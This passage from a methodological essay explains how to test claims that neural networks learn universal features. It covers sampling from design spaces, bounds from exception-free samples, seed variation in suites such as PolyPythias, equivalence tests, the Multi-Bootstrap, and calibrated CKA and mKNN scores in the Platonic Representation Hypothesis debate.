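| Architecture | Four types, all trained to classify ImageNet photographs | 64 | ω² = 0.07 | 0.33 |
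| Training task | Same architecture and data, trained for tasks such as recognizing objects or estimating depth | 23 | ω² = 0.60 | < 0.001 |
| Training without labels | Contrastive methods, which mostly compare altered copies of images, and other methods | 10 | *g* = 1.76 | 0.065 |
| Use of captions | Images only, images with captions, or both methods | 9 | ω² = 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Size of dataset | ImageNet with about 1,000 or 21,000 categories | 12 | *g* = −0.18 | > 0.99 |

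Universality was also unrelated to a model's size or accuracy. Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design factor accounts for universality and that universality reflects a general property of learned visual representations. The first conclusion is fair if it means that no factor explains all of the variation, but training task clearly mattered where the researchers could isolate it. In a separate comparison of four models, one trained only on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106. Architecture could also account for more than a quarter of the variation, since its confidence interval extends to 0.29. The comparisons that used nine or ten models are too small to rule out large effects.

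The second conclusion has the mismatch Yarkoni describes. "Learned visual representations" covers far more than this set of 162 models, but the paper defines universality relative to that set.

### Sampling from a design space

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by training the networks themselves. Radosavovic, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *On Network Design Spaces for Visual Recognition*, developed a method for this at a time when most papers compared architectures by their best models. They distinguish a design space from a loosely defined model family such as ResNet. Each network in their ResNet design space has three stages, and each stage has one of 9 depths and one of 12 widths. This gives 108 combinations per stage and 108³ = 1,259,712 networks.

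"On Network Design Spaces for Visual Recognition" trained 25,000 networks from each of four design spaces, or sets of permitted architecture settings, on a collection of small photographs. Settings were drawn at random, with every permitted value equally likely, and only networks below a size limit were used. More than 80% of the networks in the ResNet space had an error below 8%, compared with about 15% in a similar space without residual connections, which are shortcuts that add a block's input to its output. These percentages describe a definite population of networks, so another laboratory could check them by drawing new networks from the same spaces.

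A study like this can use far fewer than 25,000 networks. In a random sample of 100, the estimated share of networks below any given error differed from the share in the full sample by at most about 10 percentage points. Increasing the sample beyond 1,000 networks improved the estimate little. Training 500 of these small networks took about 250 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 192 hours for one standard ImageNet network. The same approach would take far too much computation for large language models.

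The 2019 study also shows why a released model can be unusual for its design space when its developer tried many designs and released the best one. The researchers repeatedly drew one set of 100 networks and another of 1,000 from the same space. The best network in the larger set had the lower error in 90% of trials, simply because there were more to choose from.

Choosing the boundaries of a design space still requires judgment. Radosavovic and colleagues defined two spaces for the same model family, ResNeXt, that differed only in their permitted values. One appeared clearly better, but most of the gap disappeared once they adjusted for network size. Percentages also depend on the spacing of the permitted values, since a list with more deep networks gives them more weight. A design space makes a claim precise, but the claim may not describe the networks that people train.

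*Designing Network Design Spaces* (2020) used the same method to search for better architectures. It drew 500 networks from a broad space called AnyNetX, studied how their properties related to error, and used the results to refine the space. Both papers studied accuracy, but someone testing for universality could sample networks the same way and record whether each one shows the behavior. The recurrent-network study in the previous section did not have to sample architectures, because it trained every combination on a small grid.

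### Thirty networks without an exception

Random sampling also makes it possible to calculate what a clean result is worth. Suppose that a researcher draws 30 networks independently from a design space and all of them show the behavior. If a share p of the space lacks the behavior, the probability of drawing 30 networks without an exception is (1 − p)³⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

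(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

If all 30 networks tested show the behavior, nearly 10% of the space could still lack it. For larger samples, this upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of networks tested.

| Networks drawn, with no exceptions | 95% upper bound on the share of exceptions |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If one of the 30 networks is an exception, the bound rises to about 15%. This rules out "all networks in this space" but still supports "most". Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four classifiers, which is the sample size in the first row. Even if those four had been a random sample, more than half of the population could have lacked curve detectors.

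The calculation assumes that every network in the population had the same chance of selection and that the draws were independent. Seeds of one architecture satisfy both assumptions if the researcher picks them without looking at the results. In that case, 30 seeds that all show the behavior give a valid bound for further runs of that recipe, but not for other architectures.

A convenience sample violates the assumption of equal chances, sometimes badly. Suppose that 30% of the networks people train lack some behavior, and that developers release those networks at a tenth the rate of the others. Only about 4% of released networks would then lack the behavior, and a researcher who downloaded 30 at random would have a 28% chance of finding no exceptions. A researcher who found none would use the formula to estimate that fewer than 10% of networks are exceptions, when 30% are. Downloaded models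 may also share data or ancestors, in which case 30 of them provide less evidence than 30 independent draws.

### Extrapolating to frontier models

People often want to apply findings from small open models to frontier models, the most capable models of their time. A sample of small models can't provide a statistical bound for frontier models, because they had no chance of being selected. Applying the findings to a frontier model requires assuming that it resembles the small ones in everything the behavior depends on. *Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories* (2021), a commentary on a paper by Yarkoni, argues more broadly that generalization comes from theories of what is general in a phenomenon, and that repeated observation in many settings cannot replace such theories.

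Trott's experiment shows how much such a theory can support. He used Pythia, a family of open language models, with nine seeds at each of four sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights, all trained on the same data. He tracked the attention heads that attend to the preceding token. This attention typically emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Its growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. In larger models, the attention appeared earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak.

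Trott's explanation is that attending to the preceding token is a simple operation that helps predict the next one. The same reasoning applies to any transformer that learns to predict text, so we can reasonably expect such heads in a frontier model of that kind. Their timing is harder to extrapolate. Trott's largest model is about 29 times the size of his smallest, while a model with 400 billion weights would be almost 1,000 times larger than his largest. The trend might continue that far, but his data don't cover models that large. The layer is even harder to predict because it varied even among seeds of the same small model. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, so his results do not establish what the heads contribute to the predictions of a model of any size.

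Limited disclosure makes the assumption of resemblance hard to check. In 2025, Trott acknowledged that most models come without alternative seeds or checkpoints (copies saved during training), and named Pythia and OLMo 2 as options for researchers who need them. If a developer does not publish a model's architecture and training data, outsiders cannot tell which design space it belongs to. Published weights let researchers look for the behavior directly, but one set of weights does not show how the behavior varies among seeds. A developer that trained the model only once does not have that information either.

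Trott also considers the objection that researchers will no longer need to extrapolate once automated tools can find the circuits in each new model. He replies that interpreting the results would still require a theory of which models are alike. For a question about one model, though, direct inspection is better evidence than extrapolation from other models. People without access to the weights have to state their assumptions as part of the claim, such as "If this model is a transformer trained to predict text, it probably has heads that attend to the preceding token, unless later training removed them."

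## Training enough seeds and reporting the spread

Even a universality claim about a single training recipe covers many networks, one for each possible seed. After one training run, a researcher can't tell which parts of the network's behavior come from the recipe and which from chance. Training with more seeds solves this problem, provided the researcher knows what the seeds changed and doesn't draw overly strong conclusions from a few runs.

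### What a seed changes

One seed usually controls several random choices. Besides the starting weights and the order of the data, it may determine how the software crops each image or which units it randomly switches off during training (dropout). In the *PolyPythias* language models (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a new seed changes both the starting weights and the training batches. It also changes the content of the training sequences, because the software shuffles the documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences.

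If two of these models disagree, their seeds do not show whether the weights or the data are responsible. To find out, a researcher can use one seed for the weights and another for the data, and train every combination. The smallest version of this design needs four runs. The scores here are invented:

| | Data order A | Data order B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights 1 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
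| Starting weights 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 | |

The scores range from 0.10 to 0.40 depending on the combination of weights and data order, although neither choice matters much on average. Statisticians call this an interaction. A researcher who used only data order A would conclude that the first set of weights is much better, and one who used only order B would conclude the opposite.

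Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found an interaction like this in small transformers. They crossed the starting weights and data orders of ten runs and measured how well each resulting network later adapted to a new task. No set of starting weights was good regardless of data order. A run's original score did not predict how well its weights would do with other data orders, or its data order with other weights.

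Repeating a run with the same seed may not reproduce the network exactly either. Graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. With one run per cell, a table like the one above cannot separate this noise from an interaction, so some cells need a second run.

Separate seeds for each random choice are useful for finding what causes the variation. Varying all the random choices at once is better for a claim about everything a recipe produces. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier et al., 2021) found that data sampling, starting weights and the choice of settings such as the learning rate all noticeably affect benchmark results, and recommended randomizing as many of these sources of variation as possible.

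### Suites of models with many seeds

Few researchers can afford to train a language model many times, so most use a multi-seed suite, which is a released set of networks trained identically except for the seed. Van der Wal and colleagues compare their suite with three earlier sets of runs, one of which was unreleased.

| Set of runs | Runs | Sizes (weights) | Checkpoints | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
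| MultiBERTs (2021) | 25 | One, BERT-base | 28 in each of 5 runs | Only final weights for the other 20 runs |
| Mistral GPT-2 runs (2021) | 10 | 124 million and 355 million | 600 per run | Only two sizes |
| Llama-2-7B runs (2024) | 10 | 7 billion | 21 analyzed | Not public |
| PolyPythias (2025) | 50 | 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million | 154 per run | Nothing larger than 410 million |

The MultiBERTs fill in missing words using the text on both sides, while the other models predict the next token from the text before it. PolyPythias adds 45 runs, nine seeds at each of five sizes, to the Pythia family's existing run at each size.

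That family goes up to 12 billion weights. Its developers, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), considered training all of it from several seeds. They estimated in *Pythia* that 25 seeds would cost about $10 million in computation, and decided against it. Their other figures make the estimate plausible. Training one model of each of the eight sizes took 136,070 hours on A100 graphics processors, so 25 sets would take about 3.4 million hours, or about $3 per hour at a total of $10 million.

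The largest model alone took 72,300 of those hours, more than half the total. The model with 410 million weights took 2,540, so one run of the largest model uses as many hours as about 28 runs at 410 million. This is why the suites with many seeds contain small models. A well-funded team can repeat training at a larger size, as the ten Llama-2-7B runs show, but outsiders cannot download those models to check a new claim.

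### What seeds leave alike and what they change

Van der Wal and colleagues gave their models multiple-choice tests. Models of the same size reached similar accuracy, apart from two runs discussed below. To see whether they also chose the same answers, the researchers compared each run with the original one using Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

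The agreement (κ) peaked at about 0.7 around training step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end of training. On questions with four equally popular answers, chance agreement is 25%, so at a κ of 0.5 two models choose the same answer only 62.5% of the time, even though their accuracy is similar.

The course of training was more consistent. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read grammatical and other linguistic information from the models' activations. At every model size, the probes began to improve around step 1,000, and most had leveled off by step 10,000. Scores on tests of gender bias varied a lot between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect this is because the tests are unreliable, which can make similar networks look different. Some of the tests are short or contain poor questions.

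Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the models' full predictions instead of their chosen answers. For any text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two models' probabilities p and q is

KL(p, q) = Σ p(s) log( p(s) / q(s) )

where the sum runs over all tokens s. It is zero if the models agree completely and grows as they differ. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged it over 4,662 tokens of text and over pairs of models from five of the PolyPythias seeds. The similarity between seeds went through four phases:

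| Phase | Training steps | Similarity between seeds | Predictions at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | Almost constant | All tokens about equally likely |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | Rises quickly | Approach the overall frequency of each token |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | Falls quickly | Start to depend on context |
| Slow reconvergence | 2,000 onward | Rises slowly, faster in larger models | Make better use of earlier text |

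The loss kept falling throughout, so the models were fitting the data better in the third phase even as their predictions diverged. This can happen because models that all begin by predicting word frequencies can improve on them in different ways. The smallest models never converged again and ended training about as far apart as they had started.

The averages also hide differences between words. Seeds agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words such as determiners and prepositions, but less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. They agreed less on rare tokens at the end of training than before it began. Whether language models converge across seeds therefore depends on their size, the training step and the words tested.

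It also depends on the measure. By step 1,000, when agreement on multiple-choice answers was near its peak, similarity measured by KL divergence was already falling. Fehlauer and colleagues point out that the correlation between two models can be near zero even when their predictions are almost identical. This happens with untrained models, which give every token nearly the same probability and differ only by tiny random amounts.

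The last two phases also appeared in the MultiBERTs. The earlier phases could not be checked there because the released checkpoints skip the first 20,000 steps. Fehlauer and colleagues add that the learning rate was still rising during the early phases, which may have affected their timing.

### Two unusual runs out of fifty

The two exceptions in accuracy were the runs with seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million weights. Van der Wal and colleagues flagged a run if its final accuracy on any of four tasks was more than two standard deviations from the average for its size. They flagged only these two, which were also the only runs whose loss spiked during training.

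The spikes are the stronger evidence, because a cutoff of two standard deviations is unreliable with ten runs per size. Fifty runs on four tasks make 200 checks, and if accuracies followed a bell curve, about five would exceed the cutoff by chance. The cutoff can also miss real failures. If two of ten runs fail equally badly, they shift the average and widen the standard deviation so much that neither can be more than two standard deviations from the average.

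Two of the fifty runs were unusual, and both were among the ten at the largest size, 410 million weights. By the method of the previous section, the 95% upper bound on the share of unusual runs is about 51% at that size and about 26% at each of the others, where all ten runs were normal. A study that used only one of the ten runs at the largest size would have had a one-in-five chance of picking an unusual one.

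### Same loss, different fine-tuning

Yang and Park studied a difference between seeds that stays hidden until after training. Developers usually train a model on a large general dataset (pretraining), then on a smaller one for a specific purpose (fine-tuning). Yang and Park pretrained 278 small transformers that differed only in their seed, using statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The data did not include the cities' coordinates, so the networks had to infer the map.

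They then fine-tuned each network to give the angle between two lines, each connecting a pair of cities. In every training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world. They tested whether the network could answer questions that mixed the two groups.

Final pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Lower loss was associated with higher accuracy, but too weakly (r = −0.41) to help much in choosing a run. Only two of the 27 runs with the lowest loss were among the 15 that scored at least 0.30, about as many as a random choice would include. Accuracy on unmixed questions was no more useful, since the median run reached 0.89 and some runs that did well on them failed on the mixed ones. The fine-tuning seed mattered much less, except for runs near the boundary between success and failure.

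To find the cause, Yang and Park trained two poor runs to reproduce the internal activations of a good one, before and during fine-tuning. This raised their accuracy on mixed questions to 0.28 and 0.27, while training them to reproduce the good run's outputs instead left it around 0.07. The difference that mattered was therefore in how the networks represented the cities, and it barely showed in their pretraining outputs. Copying activations from one Pythia seed to another also raised accuracy on a two-step reasoning task, from 0.256 to 0.403 at 160 million weights.

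A small number of seeds can mislead. Only 15 of the 278 runs (5.4%) scored 0.30 or more, so a researcher who trained ten seeds would have a 57% chance of seeing no such run, and might conclude that this architecture cannot learn to generalize between the groups. The toy setting probably exaggerates this problem, since the mixed questions were designed to be hard.

### A grammar effect that changes sign

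Many language-model studies still use one run per condition. *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba et al., 2026) tested the method of briefly training a model on artificial sequences, such as interleaved brackets, before training it on ordinary text. Earlier researchers had reported that this helps, and suggested that the brackets prepare the model for grammar.

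Yamaguchi and colleagues trained models with 500 million to 7 billion weights on several mixtures of data. They ran almost every configuration only once because of the cost. The runs with 3 billion weights alone used more than a trillion tokens. They trained three seeds with the brackets and three without for one configuration at that size. The table shows the effect of the brackets for each seed. The 95% intervals are calculated from the three differences and are wide because, with so few, they must extend 4.3 standard errors on either side of the average.

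| Measure | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten general benchmarks (points) | +1.9 | +1.9 | +1.7 | 1.5 to 2.1 |
| Grammar test (points) | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.9 | −1.3 to 1.8 |
| Loss when recalling an earlier list (lower is better) | −0.073 | +0.014 | −0.040 | −0.14 to 0.08 |

The general improvement is reliable in this configuration, but the effect on grammar changes sign across seeds. A study could have reported slight harm if it used only the first seed, or a benefit if it used only the third.

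The effect on recall also changes sign between seeds, which matters more for the paper's argument because Yamaguchi and colleagues attribute the general improvement to better recall. They called an effect stable if the magnitude of its average over several checkpoints exceeded its standard deviation across them. The effect met this criterion in the first seed, with an average of −0.073 and a standard deviation of 0.024, but it had the opposite sign in the second. Checkpoints from one run share a seed, so their agreement cannot show whether the effect would hold with another seed.

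Yamaguchi and colleagues acknowledge the variation but base their conclusion on recall improving in all 12 combinations of three model sizes and four data mixtures. If each result were an independent coin flip, all 12 would improve once in 4,096 attempts. Single runs under many conditions can provide good evidence for the direction of an effect, as long as their random errors are independent. They do not show how large the effect is in any one condition.

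On grammar, the paper reports "no consistent evidence" that the brackets help in the way earlier work proposed. This is a fair summary of the data, but the brackets may still affect grammar, since the interval includes gains and losses of more than a point.

### Testing for sameness

Researchers studying universality can easily make the same mistake, because they often aim to show that two kinds of network do not differ. A researcher might compare two architectures, find no statistically significant difference, and report that they behave alike. But an ordinary significance test assumes there is no difference, and rejects that assumption only if the data would be surprising enough if it were true. With few seeds, the test will rarely reject it, even if the architectures do differ. If a nonsignificant result counted as evidence of sameness, training fewer networks would make universality easier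 to establish.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts by assuming that the difference is at least as large as some margin, and the data have to rule this out. The margin is the tolerance T from the first section, and the researcher has to fix it before seeing the results. The test then takes three steps:

1. Calculate the difference between the two means and its standard error.
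2. Calculate the 90% confidence interval for the difference.
3. Declare the means equivalent only if the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin.

The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two tests, one for each end of the range, and each has a 5% error rate.

Suppose that two architectures have mean losses of 3.210 and 3.214, that the standard deviation among seeds is 0.006 for both, and that the margin is 0.010. With n seeds per architecture, the standard error of the difference is 0.006 × √(2/n). For five seeds this is 0.0038. The t distribution with 8 degrees of freedom gives a multiplier of 1.86, so the interval is

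0.004 ± 1.86 × 0.0038, or about −0.003 to 0.011

The upper end is beyond 0.010, so the test does not establish equivalence. More seeds with the same means and standard deviation would give these results:

| Seeds per architecture | 90% interval | p-value of the ordinary test | Significant difference? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.003 to 0.011 | 0.32 | No | Not shown |
| 10 | −0.001 to 0.009 | 0.15 | No | Yes |
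| 40 | 0.002 to 0.006 | 0.004 | Yes | Yes |

The ordinary test finds no significant difference with either 5 or 10 seeds, but only the 10-seed study establishes equivalence. With 40 seeds, the architectures are both significantly different and equivalent, because the difference is real but too small to matter by the standard the researcher set. Using too few seeds can also cause a study to miss true equivalence. If the two means were exactly equal, a study with five seeds per architecture would establish equivalence only a little over half the time, compared with about 95% of the time for ten.

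The equivalence margin should come from something outside the comparison, such as the smallest change in loss that affects how people can use the model. Otherwise, a researcher could see the results with five seeds, choose a margin of 0.012, and claim equivalence from the same data.

This test is also about averages, while a universality claim is about all or most networks. In the example, if losses follow a bell curve, even two runs of the same architecture would differ by more than 0.010 about 24% of the time. A claim about individual networks needs the upper bound on exceptions from the previous section.

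### The Multi-Bootstrap

The losses in that example came from a fixed set of test data. If a claim is meant to hold for new data too, a researcher has to account for chance in which seeds and which test questions were used. Sellam and colleagues (2021) proposed the Multi-Bootstrap for this in the paper that introduced the MultiBERTs.

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data already collected. Suppose that a researcher has trained two recipes with ten seeds each and tested every network on the same 1,000 questions. The Multi-Bootstrap works like this:

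1. For each recipe, make a table with a row for every seed and a column for every question. Each cell holds the network's score on that question.
2. Draw ten rows at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some seeds will appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Draw 1,000 columns in the same way, using the same columns for both recipes.
4. Average the cells of each new table and subtract one average from the other.
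5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a thousand times or more. The range that contains the middle 95% of the differences is the 95% interval.

If the researcher skipped step 2, the interval would apply only to these networks, and if they skipped step 3, only to these questions. The previous section described the same problem with people and words, which correspond here to seeds and questions.

How the researcher draws rows in step 2 depends on whether the two recipes' runs share any randomness. If run 3 of one recipe starts from the same pretrained network as run 3 of the other, for example, the researcher should draw the same rows for both recipes, so that luck shared by the paired runs cancels out. Networks with different architectures generally can't share starting weights, because their weights are arranged differently, but they can share a data order. If the runs have nothing random in common, the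 researcher should draw rows for each recipe separately.

The bootstrap needs a reasonable number of seeds. With three, one in nine draws repeats a single seed three times. The bootstrap also underestimates the uncertainty in small samples, by about 11% with five seeds and 2% with 25, and it doesn't account for the error in estimating the spread from so few runs. In the equivalence example, bootstrapping the five seeds of each architecture would give a 90% interval of about −0.002 to 0.0096, which is just inside the margin. The researcher would then declare an equivalence that the t distribution does not support.

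### What to report

A reader can judge a claim about seeds only if the report contains the following information:

- what the seed controlled, including the starting weights, the data order and any other random choices, and whether any runs shared them;
- how many runs the researchers started, how many finished, and what happened to the others;
- the result of every run, in a table or as separate points on a plot;
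- an interval for each main result, with a statement of what it covers;
- which checkpoint the results come from, or which ones the researchers averaged;
- for a claim of sameness, the margin and the reason for choosing it;
- whether the researchers fixed the number of seeds in advance or added more after seeing results.

Failed runs are easy to leave out, because researchers often stop them early or repair them. Biderman and colleagues note that when training became unstable, the developers of the language model BLOOM went back to an earlier checkpoint and skipped the data that had caused the problem. This is sensible engineering, but someone who sees only the finished model will underestimate how often the recipe fails. A researcher whose claim covers only runs that train smoothly should define "smoothly" in advance and still report how many runs did not.

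Individual results show how many runs share a behavior, which an average does not. For example, 216 of Yang and Park's 278 runs performed no better than the control level.

Reports need to explain what their intervals measure, because it is often something other than variation among seeds. In the Pythia results, the largest model scores 0.705 ± 0.006 on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. That model was trained only once, so the margin reflects the limited number of passages and cannot include variation among seeds. Newer guidance has made such margins more common. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Evan Miller, 2024) gives formulas for the error that comes from a limited set of questions. That error is the right one for a claim about one finished model, but a claim about a training recipe also needs the variation among its runs.

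## Comparing internal representations against a baseline

Repeated runs show how much a similarity score varies, but not what counts as a high score. An accuracy of 60% on four-option questions is easy to interpret because guessing gives 25%. A similarity of 0.6 between two networks' representations may be strong evidence of a shared structure or about what two unrelated networks would get, depending on the measure, the width of the networks and the number of inputs.

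### Two measures of similarity

Suppose that two networks process the same n inputs. A researcher records one layer of each network in a matrix, X or Y, with a row for every input and a column for every unit, and subtracts each column's mean. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), in its usual linear form, is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. There is an equivalent way to calculate it. For each network, make a table of the inner products between all pairs of inputs, which are large when two inputs activate the same units strongly. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables, so it equals 1 when they are proportional.

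Mutual k-nearest-neighbor overlap (mKNN) uses only part of this information. For each input i, let N_X(i) and N_Y(i) be the k other inputs with the most similar activations in each network. Then

mKNN(X, Y) = average over i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

If two networks share three of ten neighbors for the typical input, mKNN is 0.3.

Rotating a representation, reflecting it, reordering its units or multiplying all of it by one number leaves both CKA and mKNN unchanged. Adding the same vector to every input's activations also leaves CKA unchanged, but it can change mKNN if mKNN uses angles rather than Euclidean distance to find neighbors. Stretching a single direction usually changes CKA, even when the network still computes the same function. In a ReLU network, for example, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 keeps the outputs the same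 but makes that unit dominate the table of inner products. mKNN stays the same as long as each input keeps the same set of neighbors, even if the distances change.

The two measures can therefore give nearly opposite results. Suppose two networks separate 500 images of animals from 500 images of vehicles by a wide gap, but arrange the images within each group in unrelated ways. CKA will be close to 1 because the gap dominates the inner products. With k = 10, mKNN will be about 10/499, or 0.02.

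### The score of two unrelated networks

The chance level of CKA is easiest to calculate for pure noise. Assume that both networks have width d and that every activation in both networks is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

- XᵀY has d² entries. After centering, each has an expected square of n − 1, so the numerator is (n − 1)d² on average.
- XᵀX has d diagonal entries with an expected square of n² − 1, and d(d − 1) other entries with an expected square of n − 1. The total is (n − 1)d(n + d), and YᵀY has the same total.
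- Dividing the first result by the second gives d/(n + d).

This is approximate because the average of a ratio is not exactly the ratio of the averages, but it is accurate when n and d are large. At d = 768 and n = 1,000, two networks with nothing in common have a CKA of about 0.43.

For each input, mKNN finds the k nearest neighbors among the n − 1 other inputs in each network's representation. If the two sets of neighbors are unrelated, they share k²/(n − 1) neighbors on average, so the expected score is k/(n − 1). This derivation assumes that the inputs are drawn independently and that no distances are tied. It doesn't assume a normal distribution, and the expected score doesn't depend on the networks' width.

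| Inputs (n) | Width (d) | Chance level of CKA | Chance level of mKNN, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 768 | 0.43 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.010 |
| 2,500 | 768 | 0.23 | 0.004 |
| 10,000 | 768 | 0.07 | 0.001 |

Real activations are less evenly spread than noise. A few directions often carry most of the variance, in which case an effective dimension, (Σλ)²/Σλ², replaces d in the formula, where the λ are the variances along the principal directions. A layer with 768 units and an effective dimension of 50 has a chance level of only about 0.05 at n = 1,000. The formula with d therefore shows how high the chance level can be, but researchers still have to measure it for their own networks.

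CKA is also inflated when the representations really are similar. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that if two noisy representations share a signal, their CKA approaches 1 as their width grows, however weak the signal. Under the assumptions above, a pair whose CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited inputs scores about 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25 = 0.58 at d = 768 and n = 1,000. When small and large networks are tested on the same inputs, measured similarity may therefore rise with network size simply because the larger networks are wider.

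Depth causes a related problem because researchers seldom know which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so they often score every pair and report the highest. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, and two 32-layer networks have 1,024. If the scores were independent draws from a bell curve, the highest would be about 2.6 standard deviations above average in the first case and 3.2 in the second. The real effect is smaller because neighboring layers are similar. But Gröger and colleagues found that the best score between layers of pure noise still rose with the number of layers.

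### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Their remedy is a permutation test that works for any similarity measure:

1. Compute the observed score. If the study reports the best of many layer pairs, this is the best score.
2. Shuffle the rows of the second network's activations, so that each input in the first network is now paired with a random input in the second. Use the same shuffle for every layer.
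3. Recompute the score, including the search over layers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times.
5. Put the observed score and the shuffled scores in order, and take the 95th percentile as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st smallest of 201 scores.
6. Calculate the calibrated score, (observed − τ)/(1 − τ), and replace negative values with zero.

Shuffling destroys only the correspondence between inputs and leaves each network's width, effective dimension and number of layers unchanged. If the networks are unrelated, the calibrated score is above zero at most 5% of the time. A perfect score is still 1. In the example with a raw CKA of 0.58, shuffled scores would all be close to 0.43, so the calibrated score would be close to the true value of 0.25. The study of 162 vision models described in an earlier section used the same conversion.

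The search in step 3 is easy to forget. Gröger and colleagues showed that calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the highest result still inflates the score. The method also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If a dataset has ten frames from each of 100 videos, the researcher has to keep each video's frames together when shuffling.

### The dispute over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

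Calibration matters most for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, converge toward a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. Much of the evidence came from 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. The researchers fed the images to vision models and the captions to language models, computed mKNN with k = 10, and reported the score for the best-matching pair of layers. Better language models shared more neighbors with the vision models.

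Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 language models and 17 vision models, 204 pairs in all. They calculated how strongly each similarity measure correlated with the language models' ability, before and after calibration. Procrustes similarity, in the table, measures how closely a rotation can align one set of points with another. They computed it for only 48 of the pairs because it requires a lot of computation.

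| Measure | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a correction for finite samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They concluded that after calibration the evidence for global convergence largely disappears while the evidence for shared neighborhoods remains, and they named this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance on both kinds of measure, so calibration removed most of the trend in CKA but not the similarity itself. The pairs include only 12 language models, from three families, so the trend rests on less data than 204 independent pairs would provide.

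In *Back into Plato's Cave* (April 2026), Koepke, Zverev and colleagues also questioned the neighborhood evidence. The ten nearest neighbors among 1,024 images are the nearest 1%, and in such a small collection two models may pick the same image of a car because there is no better match. In a collection of millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When they searched for neighbors among 15 million images and captions, mKNN with k = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models stayed about as similar as before.

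The lower score is about 12,000 times chance and the higher one 14 times, so a reader who looked only at the ratio would think agreement had grown. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so 0.8% overlap cannot count as convergence. This is a fair objection to a strong reading of the hypothesis. Agreement was stable when k was fixed at 1% of the collection, which suggests that the models share broad categories and differ on finer distinctions. Koepke and colleagues also found that the trend with language ability weakened in a collection of a million images and leveled off for recent models.

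In September, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) replied in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that mKNN and CKA differ in two ways. CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities, while mKNN is local and uses only the identity of the neighbors. To separate the two differences, they needed a global measure that disregards distances. They built each network's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and counted the links that two networks' trees share.

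After calibration, this overlap also tended to increase with model size, and across the 204 pairs it had a rank correlation of 0.968 with mKNN. You et al. then gave each shared link or neighbor a weight between 0 and 1 according to how well the two networks agreed on its length. With a moderate penalty, under which a 10% difference in length reduces the weight to 0.39, the local score kept 39% of its value and the global score kept 35%. With a penalty ten times as strict, both kept less than 6%, and the trend with model size flattened. The researchers concluded that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

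*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) challenged parts of both recent papers. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbor, and these links made up about 88% of the links that the vision and language models shared. Comparing spanning trees is therefore mostly another way to measure local agreement. The models shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but no trend with model size was established.

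Their criticism of the recalibration concerns the search over layers. The best observed score and the best shuffled score can come from different layers, as in this invented example:

| Layer pair | Observed CKA | Shuffled CKA | Calibrated by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Late layers | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Best of both | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.17 |

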